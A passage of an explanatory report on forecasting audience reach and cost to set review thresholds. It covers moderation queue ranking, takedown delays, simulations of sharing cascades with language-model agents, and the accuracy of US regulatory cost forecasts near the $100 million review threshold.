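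How much the model relied on each kind of input is a better clue. The researchers shuffled inputs between posts and measured how much worse the forecasts became. Views of the post itself accounted for 53% of the total importance in predicting how many views it would gain, facts about the page for 16%, views of the page's earlier posts for 9% and the content for 1%. A forecast at the moment of posting would lack the most important input and have to rely mainly on the page, much as Martin and colleagues' forecasts relied on the author's track record. Facebook is better placed to predict beforehand how quickly a post will fade, because the page and its earlier posts together accounted for 64% of the importance in predicting α.

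The system is several years old, and some newer models extract more information from a post's content. Gocmen and colleagues instead accepted that forecasts of views would stay uncertain and studied which post a reviewer should read next.

### Why the largest forecast should not always come first

Gocmen and colleagues wanted to minimize the number of times people see rule-breaking posts before a reviewer removes them. A small example from their paper shows how reviewers can fall short of this goal by starting with the post that is gaining views fastest, or with the one that has the most expected views still to come.

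Suppose one text post and one video arrive each day, equally likely to break the rules, and a reviewer has time to check one item a day. A text post gets 2 views a day for five days. A video gets 3 views on its first day, after which half of the videos get no more views and the other half get 6 a day for four more days. A new video therefore ranks above a text post on both current views (3 to 2) and expected total views (15 to 10). Under either ranking, the reviewer checks the new video every day and never reaches the text posts, so each text post gets its full 10 views.

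The reviewer could instead wait a day before checking each video. If yesterday's video has become popular, the reviewer removes it. If it has stopped getting views, the reviewer reads today's text post. Each video now gets 3 views on its first day, and half of the text posts get their full 10, so the average falls from 10 views a day to 8. Waiting helps because the reviewer no longer spends time on videos that nobody would have watched.

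To apply this to a real queue, Gocmen and colleagues put a price on a review, measured in views. They compare the choice to a skier's decision between renting skis each day and buying a pair. Leaving a post up for another day is like renting, and reviewing it is like buying. Someone who can still buy tomorrow should not count the whole cost of a long season of rentals as a reason to buy today. In the practical version of their method, a post's priority is

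p × (views in the last period + expected value of the smaller of γ and the remaining views),

where p is the probability that the post breaks the rules and γ is a cap related to the price of a review. With a cap of zero, this is the rule that Meta deployed. With no cap, it is close to ranking by total expected views.

The cap lowers the priority of posts that have a small chance of reaching a very large audience. The earlier image had a 1 in 500 chance of reaching a million people, which justified a review before release. In a queue with a cap of 100,000 views, that chance adds only about 200 expected views instead of 2,000. A post that is certain to get 1,000 views and is just as likely to break the rules would be reviewed first. If the image does spread widely, its rising view count will move it up the queue. A check before release offers no later chance to catch the image, so the estimate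 used there has to include the full million.

The estimate changes as a post gets more views. In the tests, the model recalculated each post's priority every day from the post's age, total views so far and views on each of the last three days.

Gocmen and colleagues ran those tests on the daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos, not on Meta's moderation data. They gave each video a random probability of breaking the platform's rules and simulated a queue in which reviewers could check between 1% and 20% of incoming videos. The new ranking rule reduced views of rule-breaking videos by at least 3.6% compared with ranking by recent views or by forecast views. It also needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews to prevent as many of these views as either alternative. Needing fewer reviews could matter to companies that employ tens of thousands of reviewers, but the researchers do not report this reduction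 from a live queue.

An idealized version of the rule that used each video's actual future views did far better, so uncertainty about reach still substantially worsened the better rule's results. Part of that gap would remain even with the best possible forecast. The random probabilities also mean that rule-breaking videos in the simulation spread just like harmless ones, an assumption Gocmen and colleagues say they did not formally test. If harmful posts tend to spread faster or in sharper bursts, waiting a day could be worse than their results suggest.

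### What waiting costs

In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how long illegal posts stay up and simulated how much the delay matters. Their data came from a public database of moderation decisions that platforms submit under the EU's Digital Services Act. For each post that a platform removed as illegal in 2024, they counted the days between publication and removal.

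The researchers estimated average delays of 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. They call these figures optimistic because their method gives little weight to the longest delays. The platforms' figures are also hard to compare. Copyright violations made up about 92% of YouTube's cases, and platforms label fewer than 1% of their moderation decisions as concerning illegal content.

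The researchers then simulated posts spreading through a network of about 10,000 accounts based on Twitter data, and removed illegal posts at different speeds. When the average delay was under nine hours, removal cut both the number of users who saw any illegal post and the total views of such posts by 95% or more. With an average delay of one day, the reduction was only about 60%. When the average delay exceeded 46 days, removal made almost no difference to the amount of illegal content in circulation.

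Facebook's data suggest that a month is too long. Haimovich and colleagues found that a typical page post collects 95% of its views within about three days. If removals followed the curve that Truong and colleagues fitted for Facebook, by then Facebook would have removed only about 9% of the illegal posts it eventually took down. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different posts from different years, but the gap is large.

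Ranking the queue better would remove only part of the delay, because ranking cannot help with posts that are not yet in the queue. Platforms report that they usually act within 24 hours of a notification, so Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone has flagged the post. Their simulation assumes that illegal posts are no more appealing than others and leaves out recommendations from outside a user's network, so its exact thresholds may not hold on Facebook.

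### Limiting distribution until review

A platform can also slow a post's spread while the post awaits review. Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only in obvious cases. For the rest, they suggest showing the post to fewer people until someone has assessed it.

The main objection is that this suppresses lawful speech. Truong and colleagues describe how France's Constitutional Council struck down the Loi Avia, a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content. The Council held that illegality is often not obvious, and that the deadline left no time to wait for a judge. The researchers add that the threat of fines encourages platforms to remove too much. They also cite a study of comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% were legal, depending on the country and platform, although users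 may have deleted some themselves.

Slowing a post is milder than removing it and can be reversed, but the delay can still permanently reduce the post's audience. In the earlier example with an α of 0.5, a post gets 63% of its remaining views in the next two days. If the platform hides it for those two days, some of those viewers will never see it, especially if it is about breaking news. Early popularity also brings more views later, so a lawful post hidden for its first two days may never catch up.

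A platform could limit how far a doubtful post spreads before review instead of hiding it from the start. For example, it could let every such post reach 1,000 views and then hold it there until a reviewer has read it. Most posts would not be affected, because views have a heavy tail and most posts would never pass 1,000. The platform would not need to forecast reach, since the view count shows when a post has reached the limit. Software companies use a similar method when they send an update to a small share of computers first.

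This answers much of the objection, but it still restricts lawful posts that many people want to see, including news. Truong and colleagues did not simulate reduced distribution, so they don't estimate how much harm it would prevent or how many views lawful posts would lose. Both depend on how quickly reviewers respond. If they clear a post within an hour, its author may barely notice the pause. If more posts reach the limit than reviewers can read, the platform has to either lift the limit after a fixed time, which lets some harmful posts through unread, or leave lawful posts stuck at 1,000 views without review.

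## Simulating an audience with language models

Capping a doubtful post at 1,000 views still lets 1,000 people see it before anyone has checked it. To estimate its spread before release, an operator could show the output to simulated people and count how many pass it on. Language models make this easy to try, because the operator can describe a person and a situation in a prompt and ask what that person would do. If this worked, a check before release would have something like the early signals that greatly improved forecasts on Reddit and Facebook.

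In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied how well the behavior of such a simulated population can be forecast. They placed 1,000 copies of Mistral 7B, a small language model, on an artificial social network and showed them one of four political posts. The prompt described a social media user who tries to maximize engagement, and included the post's text and the number of followed accounts that supported it. The researchers asked each copy to answer YES or NO on whether to reshare the post.

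Each run began with a randomly chosen group of agents already sharing the post. In every round, an agent decided again whether to share the post if more of its contacts had shared it since its last decision. Agents had no memory of earlier rounds and could not take back a share. The run ended after the first round without a new share.

### Measuring one agent to forecast a thousand

A full simulation covers only one network and one starting group at a time. Baumann and Starnini wanted a forecast that would carry over to other networks, so they measured how a single agent responds. They define

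f(m, k) = the probability that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it.

To estimate it, they sent the model the same prompt 200 times for each pair of m and k and counted the YES answers. Covering 147 values of k between 1 and 155 took about two million queries per post.

The table shows some results for two of their networks. Agents in the sparse network have two contacts on average. In the network with hubs, most agents have three to five, but about one in nine has ten or more. The last two columns give the share of agents that must start out sharing for the post to reach half the population.

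| Post | Shares when 1 of 2 contacts has | Shares when 1 of 3 contacts has | Start needed, sparse network | Start needed, network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 41% | 20% | 21% | 6% |
| Migration must be stopped | 4% | 2% | over 30% | 13% |
| The police should be defunded | 69% | 23% | 19% | 10% |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 100% | 82% | 1.6% | 4% |

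The researchers calculated those starting shares from f(m, k) in four steps.

1. An agent gets a new decision each time another contact shares. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is one minus the probability that it declined every time: F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)). If the probability is 0.2 after the first contact and 0.5 after the second, F is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.
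2. Let q be the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link ends up sharing. Either it belongs to the starting group, which makes up a share s of the population, or its other contacts lead it to share. So q = s + (1 − s) × A(q), where A(q) is the average of F when each of those other contacts has shared with probability q. Agents with many contacts count for more in this average, because more links lead to them.
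3. Starting from q = 0, the researchers work out the right-hand side, use the result as the new q, and repeat until it stops changing.
4. With that q, they average F over the whole population, counting each agent once, and add the starting group. The result is the final size of the cascade.

Physicists call this a *mean-field* calculation because it replaces each agent's particular contacts with average ones.

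Whether a post can spread widely from a small start depends mainly on f(1, k), the response to a single sharer. If every agent has three contacts, a new sharer has two besides the one who passed the post on. For the gun post, each of those two shares with probability 0.82, so one sharer leads to 1.64 more on average and the cascade grows. For the post about limiting migration, the probability is 0.20, so one sharer leads to 0.4 more on average and a small cascade dies out. On the actual sparse network, where the number of contacts varies, the figure for the gun post was 0.79. That is just too low for the post to spread everywhere from a tiny start, but once 1.6% of agents started out sharing, the cascade jumped to about 73% of the population.

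The calculation closely matched the full simulations on all three kinds of network tested, although the post about the police spread slightly earlier than forecast. The match is between averages over many runs, and near the point where a post takes off, one run might cover most of the network while another with the same settings stops early. The full simulations also started with at least 20 sharers in 1,000, whereas a chatbot's answer typically starts with one user posting it.

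### Why the number of contacts matters

The number of contacts who had shared a post affected whether these agents shared it, even when the fraction was the same. The probability of sharing was at most 1% for every post when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Many models of contagion instead assume that people join in once a fixed fraction of their contacts has.

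To see how much this affects a forecast, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses over every value of k (the number of contacts) in the network and gave all agents that average response. On the network with hubs, only 11% of agents have ten or more contacts, but they carry 94% of the weight in the average because their numbers of contacts vary so widely. The average response is therefore close to that of a hub, and hubs share when a smaller fraction of their contacts has shared. For the post about limiting migration, the average response passed 50% when about a fifth of contacts had shared, while agents with three to five contacts, who make up most of the network, needed between 37% and 46%. In the resulting forecast, all four posts took off when 1% of agents or fewer shared at the start, but they actually needed 4% to 13%.

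A gate that relied on this forecast would hold many posts that were not going to spread, and it could let through a post that was about to. For the gun post, the average response to one sharer among three contacts on the sparse network was 45% instead of 82%. The forecast missed the large cascade there and underestimated its final size by up to half the population.

Better averages reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Across all posts and networks, the simple average misestimated the final size by 14% of the population. Weighting it by how many agents had each number of contacts cut the error to 9%, and weighting it by how many links led to those agents cut it to 8%. Testing an agent in one large group worked even worse. When the researchers gave everyone the response of an agent with 155 contacts, every post took off at once if they matched responses by the fraction of sharers, and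 almost nothing spread if they matched them by the number of sharers.

The error also varied between posts in ways that the network's structure could not explain, so no standard correction would work. An operator could only correct the error by measuring the response at each number of contacts.

### Why these agents are easier to predict than people

The forecast matches the simulation closely partly because of the design, as Baumann and Starnini point out. An agent sees only the post, m and k, and it gets the same prompt in the measurement as in the simulation, so f(m, k) captures everything that affects its decision. The researchers could also query the agent as often as they liked, and it stayed the same across two million queries.

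A person would remember the question and also care who had shared the post and what else was in the news. People may not even respond to the number of contacts as these agents do. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype in which the fraction of a user's contacts who had to adopt before the user did seemed not to depend on how many contacts the user had. They also cite research on Twitter, where well-connected users were less likely to share any given message because more messages competed for their attention.

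The results may not carry over to other AI agents either, since the tests used one small model, one prompt and four posts. Agents with memories or distinct personalities would need further measurements, because m and k would no longer determine their decisions.

### Simulated cascades and real ones

*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) compared simulations with real repost cascades on the social network Bluesky. The main comparison covered a harmless post about entertainment and three hateful posts from early 2026, aimed at trans people, Muslims and diversity programs. The harmless post had almost 4,000 reposters, and the hateful posts had between 2,200 and 3,000 each. Huang created an agent for each reposter, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini inferred the agent's profile from the person's biography and recent posts. The same model then estimated how likely each agent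 was to repost, given its profile, the post's text and how many of the accounts it followed had already reposted it.

The simulation could not reproduce the size of the hateful cascades because it let a post travel only along follower links among the original author and the reposters, and there were too few of those links. Even if every agent had passed the post to all its followers, the three hateful cascades would have reached only 8%, 15% and 24% of their real size, compared with 87% for the harmless one. Huang attributes this to the hateful posts spreading largely through Bluesky's algorithmic feeds.

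Huang therefore compared features that do not depend on size. Between 98% and 100% of the simulated reposters were hostile to the group or program in question, as were 97% to almost 100% of the real ones. This is weak evidence, because Huang modeled the agents on the real reposters, and nearly any selection from them would have been just as hostile. Four simple rules that ignored the text of the post came slightly closer to the real figures. The prompt also stated that hostile users with a record of engaging with toxic posts share such content 70% to 95% of the time. The agents reproduced the branching of the cascades better than the simple rules did, but a version without individual profiles did better still. Huang describes the simulator as a tool for generating hypotheses.

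In a pilot test in the same study, Huang asked the model to play the user, and it often refused to share hateful posts. Simulated users shared them at most 5% of the time, compared with 92% for the harmless post. AI companies train their models not to spread hate, so a simulated audience may be least likely to share the outputs that a safety gate should catch. The model refused less often when Huang instead asked for the probability that a described user would repost.

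Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report far better results in *MIDSim*, a simulation that adds recommendations and search to follower links. They simulated how news of a reviewer leak at ICLR, a machine learning conference, spread on Weibo, RedNote and Twitter in late 2025. The simulated totals of shares and comments differed from the real ones by 2% to 7%.

But this was a single event, and the agents again represented people who had taken part in it. Knowing who took part makes the number of shares and comments much easier to estimate. Guessing one share or comment per person would have given errors of 14% on Weibo, 17% on RedNote and 36% on Twitter, which are smaller than those of several standard models in the comparison. The researchers also set the chance of seeing posts from followed accounts to 5.5% on Twitter and 100% on the other two platforms. If they chose those values to fit this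 event, the simulation's errors on a new one could be much larger.

Small mistakes about individuals can also add up over a cascade. *Bias Cascade* (Yao, 2026) tested language models on 30 scenarios based on classic social experiments. The best model scored 0.847 when it predicted the direction of an effect directly, but only 0.453 when agents acted the experiment out. Simulations with longer chains of cause and effect tended to do worse. The gap may overstate how much accuracy simulation loses, since the models' training data probably described many of these experiments.

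### Asking a model for the answer directly

An operator could skip the simulated network and ask a language model how popular something will be. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Forecasting the Buzz* with 7,532 hashtags that had trended on Weibo in late 2024. They gave three models some examples and asked them to predict the views of other hashtags. The rank correlation between predicted and actual views was 0.02 to 0.08, barely better than a random order. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier hashtags scored 0.27 to 0.33.

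The language models were more useful when they described a hashtag's topic, likely audience and timing, and a statistical model used those descriptions to make the forecast. The best correlation then rose to 0.39, but a typical forecast was still wrong by a factor of nearly three. Every hashtag in the data had already trended, so the test does not show whether the method can distinguish hashtags that will trend from the many that never do.

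Those language models are old, but simply asking for a forecast was again the least accurate approach in 2026 tests by Sahu and colleagues. When few or no replies were available, showing the model similar past posts worked about as well as fine-tuning, or better.

Describing the imagined reader in more detail does not always improve predictions. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used 190 experiments in which the website Upworthy tested several headlines and one clearly drew the most clicks. Two language models each rated the headlines both as a panel of ten people with different demographic profiles and as a generic reader. The panel picked the winner 39% to 42% of the time, and the generic reader 55% to 62%. Random guessing would have been right about 30% of the time in a larger set of these experiments. On Reddit titles, the panel did better than the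 generic reader. Maiorano, who has a commercial interest in such tools, does not claim to know why.

Language models may forecast poorly in part because they misjudge what people like. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Models asked to write more engaging answers added evidence and step-by-step reasoning, but the popularity of real answers was more closely associated with emotion and memorable phrasing. A predictor trained on the models' answers did no better than chance at identifying engaging answers by real people. A simulated audience with the same tastes would underestimate the appeal of false claims that are angry and memorable.

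Simulation has done better at narrow comparisons with good data. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar and Perelli (2026) built agents at Amazon from records of real users' behavior. Across 40 product tests, the agents predicted the direction of the result with 75% to 80% accuracy. Such predictions could help a company choose between two versions of a page, but they don't show whether an output will reach ten people or a million, which is the estimate a gate requires.

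### Where simulation could inform a gate

Simulation works best when the audience is made of AI agents. Suppose a company runs thousands of agents that exchange messages, and it worries that a false claim or a faulty instruction could spread among them. The company knows which models and prompts the agents use and which agents message each other, so it can measure their responses beforehand, which nobody can do for the followers of a Twitter account.

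Two million queries is too many for checking every message, but the company may not need that many. In the network with hubs, agents have about six contacts on average and make at most one decision per contact, so simulating one full cascade takes at most about 6,000 decisions. Running the simulation 100 times would take less than a third as many queries as measuring f(m, k). The measurement is worth making when the network is much larger, or when the company wants to compare many networks and starting groups for the same message.

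The company could also use the measurements to make cascades less likely. Baumann and Starnini note that a platform can show the number of earlier shares, the fraction, or neither, and that this choice changes how agents respond. Their analysis also shows which agents most affect a cascade's final size. On uneven networks these are the hubs, so a company with limited time should check them first.

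Such a forecast counts agents, so the company would still have to work out how many people each agent affects. One agent may manage a single person's calendar and another a whole firm's payroll. The method also needs to be tested on agents in actual use. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is one possible source of data. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) traces cascades there by looking for phrases of two to five words that recur in different agents' posts. Two agents can easily use the same two words by coincidence, so a good test would need records of what each agent saw before it posted.

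For human audiences, none of these studies ran the test that matters most for deciding whether to release an output. That test would require researchers to record their forecasts before posting, simulate everyone who might see the post instead of only those who shared it, and include posts that hardly spread. They should also compare the simulation with a forecast based on the author's track record, which takes almost no computation.

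## The $100 million threshold in US regulatory review

US government agencies forecast the effects of their regulations, and researchers have later checked some of those forecasts against what happened. The forecasts also determine how closely a regulation is examined. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, an agency must write a full cost-benefit analysis of any rule that it expects to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. An AI operator would need a similar threshold, measured in people instead of dollars.

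### How the forecast sets the level of scrutiny

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews draft rules that count as "significant". Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, quote the order's definition, which a rule can meet in any of four ways:

- It has an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million, or does material harm to the economy, jobs, the environment, public health or certain other interests.
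- It interferes with another agency's action.
- It changes the budgetary impact of entitlements, grants, fees or loans.
- It raises new legal or policy issues.

Rules that meet the first test are "economically significant" and need the full analysis, which estimates the costs and benefits of the rule and its alternatives. A rule that meets only one of the other tests still goes to OIRA, but with a much shorter assessment. A rule that meets none goes ahead without OIRA review. The tests that don't depend on money partly protect against bad forecasts, since OIRA can still review a novel rule that the agency wrongly expects to be cheap.

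OIRA completed 554 reviews in 2024, of which 172 concerned rules in the top tier, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) reports that a review typically takes about two and a half months. Under an earlier order, in force from 1981 to 1993, OIRA reviewed an average of 2,382 drafts a year, according to the unsigned reference page *Executive Order 12866*.

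According to the same page, the agency lists its planned rules in a twice-yearly government agenda, and those entries are the starting point for deciding which rules are significant. The agency has to sort the rules using a rough forecast, because the sorting helps decide whether it will write a full analysis. It prepares a careful forecast mainly for rules already above the threshold. McLaughlin and Mulligan (2020), in *Three Myths about Federal Regulation*, found that published rules rarely contain any quantified costs or benefits, so in most cases there is no number to check later.

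### How the line has moved

In April 2023, President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million and ordered that it be adjusted for economic growth every three years. Richard Revesz, then head of OIRA, said the aim was to focus the government's resources where they do the most good, according to ExecutiveGov's *Executive Order Seeks to Update Regulatory Review Process*. US consumer prices had roughly doubled since 1993, so the new threshold was close to the original in real terms.

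President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which restored the $100 million threshold. A month later, he extended the system to most independent agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve, according to Ballotpedia's *Significant rule*. Under OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), these agencies must send their rules to OIRA at every stage, and OIRA determines which rules are significant.

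The $100 million definition was still in use in the second half of 2026. It appears in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list dated July 19. OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* also lists a proposed rule that arrived on August 20 as economically significant. The rule concerns fees for a program that lets foreign students work in the US. Crews counts 243 rules above the threshold in the government's plans, a large share of them deregulatory. Deregulatory rules can qualify because the order refers to an effect on the economy, which can be a saving or a cost.

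Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold every year, so the government has to analyze more and more rules that would have been considered too small when the threshold was set. A threshold based on reach would have a similar problem if an AI company's audience grew and nobody adjusted the number. The president can change the $100 million threshold by executive order, whereas Congress had to pass a law to change the size thresholds for banks.

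### How accurate the forecasts were

For *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) looked for rules that had both an agency's cost forecast and a detailed later study of the actual costs. They consulted more than 50 experts, but often could not find the evidence that some of the experts believed existed for particular rules. They ended up with 25 rules, mostly from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

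The researchers called a forecast accurate if the later estimate fell within the forecast's own error bounds, or within 25% of the forecast if the agency had given a single figure. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules, too low for two and accurate for five. The researchers could not tell for the other six. The paper's abstract gives six underestimates, and others have repeated that figure, but in the paper's results six is the number of underestimates of cost per unit of pollution removed. The version published in 2000 covers 28 rules and has similar results. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reports that, in this version, forecasts of total cost were too high for about half of the rules and too low for only three.

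Harrington and colleagues give several reasons for the high forecasts. Agencies usually assumed that companies would comply using existing technology, but companies often found something cheaper or better. For example, the agency expected equipment to remove 80% to 85% of the sulfur dioxide from power plant smoke, but it typically removed about 95%. Agencies also softened some rules at the last minute without updating the estimate. In other cases they deliberately estimated the highest plausible cost, because a figure that proved too low could embarrass them or weaken the rule in court.

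Morgenstern later reviewed nine new case studies, with 34 comparisons between forecasts and outcomes, in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018). Of the 12 cost forecasts, ten were too high and two were too low. Of the 22 forecasts of benefits or effectiveness, ten were too high, six were too low and six were accurate. Nine of the ten cost overestimates come from two case studies, one on household appliances and one on loans for water treatment, so they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than the totals suggest. In one of the two cost underestimates, the price of the credits that fuel companies needed to comply with a renewable fuel rule, an upper bound on the rule's cost, exceeded the EPA's estimate by as much as 1,400%.

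None of these samples is random. Morgenstern's team wanted to study whole classes of rules but lacked the data, so it chose proposals from researchers on merit and originality. Morgenstern warns against drawing statistical conclusions from them. Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules, and 11 of the studies concerned a single program for trading sulfur dioxide permits. Researchers favor such programs because permits have a public price and power plants report detailed data. This preference could make overestimates of cost look more common than they are, since agencies in the 1999 sample overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that used market incentives. For nearly 70% of the rules that Fraas and colleagues examined, companies complied in substantially different ways than the EPA had expected, but only a few of the studies contain much information about total cost.

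A broader review by OMB in 2005, which Simpson summarizes, found a more even split. Of 40 cost forecasts, 16 were too high, 12 were too low and 12 were about right. Nine of OMB's cases came from Harrington and colleagues, so the two reviews are not independent.

### Why frequent overestimates may not be a bias

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that forecasts can be too high most of the time and still be right on average. Suppose nine out of ten rules cost $50 million each and the other costs $550 million, but nobody can tell in advance which one will be expensive. The mean is $100 million. An agency that forecasts $100 million for every rule will overestimate nine of the ten, but its forecasts will add up to the right total. If it halved its forecasts because most had been too high, it would underestimate the total by half.

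To test for bias, Simpson collected 18 pairs of forecast and actual costs from the US, Canada, the UK and the Netherlands, and fitted a line that predicts the actual cost from the forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should pass through the origin with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.95 and the line passed close to the origin, so Simpson could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

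The fitted line had an R² of 0.89, but one Dutch waste program accounts for about 65% of the variation in actual costs, so the fit depends heavily on a single good forecast. Individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times the actual cost. Simpson concludes that inaccuracy may be a bigger problem with the forecasts than bias.

### Errors in the number of people or plants affected

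A rule's total cost is a quantity multiplied by a cost per unit, and its total benefit is the same quantity multiplied by a benefit per unit, so an error in the quantity affects both. Harrington and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary rule that requires 100 factories to cut their daily emissions from 100 units to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per factory. The agency expects the rule to remove 7,500 units a day for $20 million. If there are actually 150 factories, the rule will remove 11,250 units a day for $30 million, so both forecasts were too low by the same proportion.

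Errors can also cancel out. Suppose there are 200 factories, each emitting only 50 units, and each spends $100,000 to cut that to 25. The total cost is again $20 million, as forecast, although the agency was wrong about the number of factories, their emissions and the cost per factory. The rule removes only 5,000 units instead of 7,500. A gate based only on total cost would have sorted this rule correctly by luck.

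The quantity is the closest equivalent to reach in these forecasts, and it was a major source of error. In the 1999 study, agencies overestimated the reduction in pollution or exposure for nine rules, underestimated it for four, and were accurate for ten. The EPA and OSHA were about as likely to underestimate the cost per unit as to overestimate it, so they tended to overestimate total costs largely because of errors in the quantities. For instance, OSHA greatly overestimated how many workers its cotton dust rule would affect.

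Other forecasts failed because people did not respond as expected. Many companies did not fully comply with OSHA's rule on coke ovens, so, as Harrington and colleagues note, they spent less than forecast and workers got less protection. In another case, officials chose a looser limit on a chemical in cattle because of an estimate that a stricter one would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. When the stricter limit took effect, farmers adapted and had to destroy three.

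### Wrong by half and still on the right side

A forecast that is far too high or too low can still put a rule in the correct tier. If an agency forecasts that a rule will cost $500 million and it costs $250 million, the forecast was twice the actual cost, but the rule still belonged above the $100 million threshold. If the agency forecasts $110 million and the rule costs $95 million, the forecast counts as accurate by the 25% standard but puts the rule in the wrong tier.

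Simpson's 18 pairs show how much this matters. The table gives six of them, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Within 25% | Same side of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (US) | 1,000 | 253 | No | Yes |
| Cotton dust (US) | 280 | 83 | No | No |
| Workplace lead (US) | 224 | 20 | No | No |
| Major accident hazards (UK) | 155 | 416 | No | Yes |
| Water pollution (Ontario) | 58 | 51 | Yes | Yes |
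| Food hygiene (UK) | 5 | 25 | No | Yes |

Nine of the 18 forecasts were off by more than 25%, but only the ones for cotton dust and workplace lead were on the wrong side of $100 million. Both would have triggered a full analysis of a rule that turned out to cost less than that. With a threshold of $200 million, the forecast for the British rule on major accidents would also have been on the wrong side. That rule was forecast to cost $155 million, so it would have avoided a full analysis, but it actually cost $416 million.

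This is only an illustration, because most of the rules are not American, some of the Dutch entries cover whole areas of policy, and not all of the figures are clearly annual. The count also includes only costs, while the order covers other effects on the economy. The forecasts did well partly because few were near $100 million. If no forecast is wrong by more than a factor of two, only rules with forecasts between $50 million and $200 million can end up on the wrong side of the threshold, and two of the 18 were in that range.

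The same arithmetic applies to AI outputs. In the earlier batch of 10,000 outputs, each output reached 1, 100, 10,000 or a million people. A gate with a threshold of 1,000 people would have sorted them all correctly even if every forecast had been off by a factor of nine. Forecasts for single social media posts can be off by much more than that, so a gate based on them would still sort many posts incorrectly.

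None of the retrospective studies discussed here measures how often agencies put rules on the wrong side of the $100 million threshold. Rules wrongly placed below it would be especially hard to count, because a rule that an agency considers small seldom gets a careful forecast or a later study. But Fraas and colleagues note that only five of the 18 EPA rules in OMB's 2005 review were economically significant, so a researcher could start by checking how many of the other 13 turned out to have large effects.

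The two kinds of mistake also have very different consequences. Morgenstern describes the full analyses as "million-dollar-plus studies", so a false alarm on a rule just below the $100 million line wastes money equal to roughly 1% of the rule's effect in one year, plus staff time and delay. After a miss, a rule with large effects may go into force before anyone has carefully compared it with the alternatives. If the full analysis often improves rules, the government should accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses.

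### Whether agencies stay below the line on purpose

An agency that wants to avoid a full analysis could split a $150 million rule into two $75 million rules, lower its estimate, or publish its policy as guidance instead of a formal rule. In *OIRA Avoidance*, a law review note, Cohen points out that the order gives agencies an incentive to act outside formal rulemaking. Cohen also calls it plausible that agencies split rules, citing an unpublished manuscript, but that is not evidence that they do.

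The best-known account of agencies avoiding review is *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (Nou 2013). It examines how agencies with limited resources might act strategically to reduce the White House's influence over their policies. Its framework yields testable hypotheses, including some about what agencies do when a new president takes office. The framework explains why an agency might avoid review but does not estimate how often agencies do so.

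The evidence that officials skew estimates is better for public construction. Harrington and colleagues cite a biography of Robert Moses, who ran many of New York's public works and routinely understated their cost to win quick approval. Once construction had begun, he would raise the estimate, usually several-fold, and ask for more money. They also cite a study of rail projects in eight US cities, where local officials greatly overestimated ridership and underestimated costs. The study attributed this to federal subsidies that favored expensive projects.

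Harrington and colleagues found no sign that the EPA or OSHA systematically underestimated costs, even though a low estimate makes a rule easier to defend. They suggest that regulators differ from construction agencies in who has a reason to challenge their estimates. A construction agency and its contractors both benefit from a low estimate, but a company facing a new regulation has a strong reason to complain about one. Nobody has as strong a reason to challenge an estimate that is too high, so those errors tend to go uncorrected. They think, for example, that someone would probably have corrected the error in OSHA's formaldehyde estimate if it had made the rule look too cheap.

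An AI company that forecasts the reach of its own outputs would be more like Moses. A low forecast would let it release a product sooner, and the people who might be harmed would probably never see the forecast. Canada's rules for automated government decisions have a similar weakness, because departments fill in the questionnaire that determines how much scrutiny their own systems get. An outside auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes could provide the check that industry provides on regulations.

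However, the finding about the EPA and OSHA provides little evidence of how agencies behave near the threshold. The studies cover rules with detailed forecasts, and many of those rules had such forecasts because they were above the threshold. If an agency had lowered an estimate to keep a rule below it, the rule would probably not be in the sample.

A more direct test would check whether unusually many forecasts fall just under $100 million and unusually few just over it, as they should if agencies split rules or shade their estimates. The threshold changes since 2023 make the test sharper, because the cluster should have moved to just under $200 million while Biden's order was in force and then moved back. Honest forecasting errors would not follow the threshold. The main obstacle is that so few published rules include a numerical forecast.

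## Bank size tiers and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

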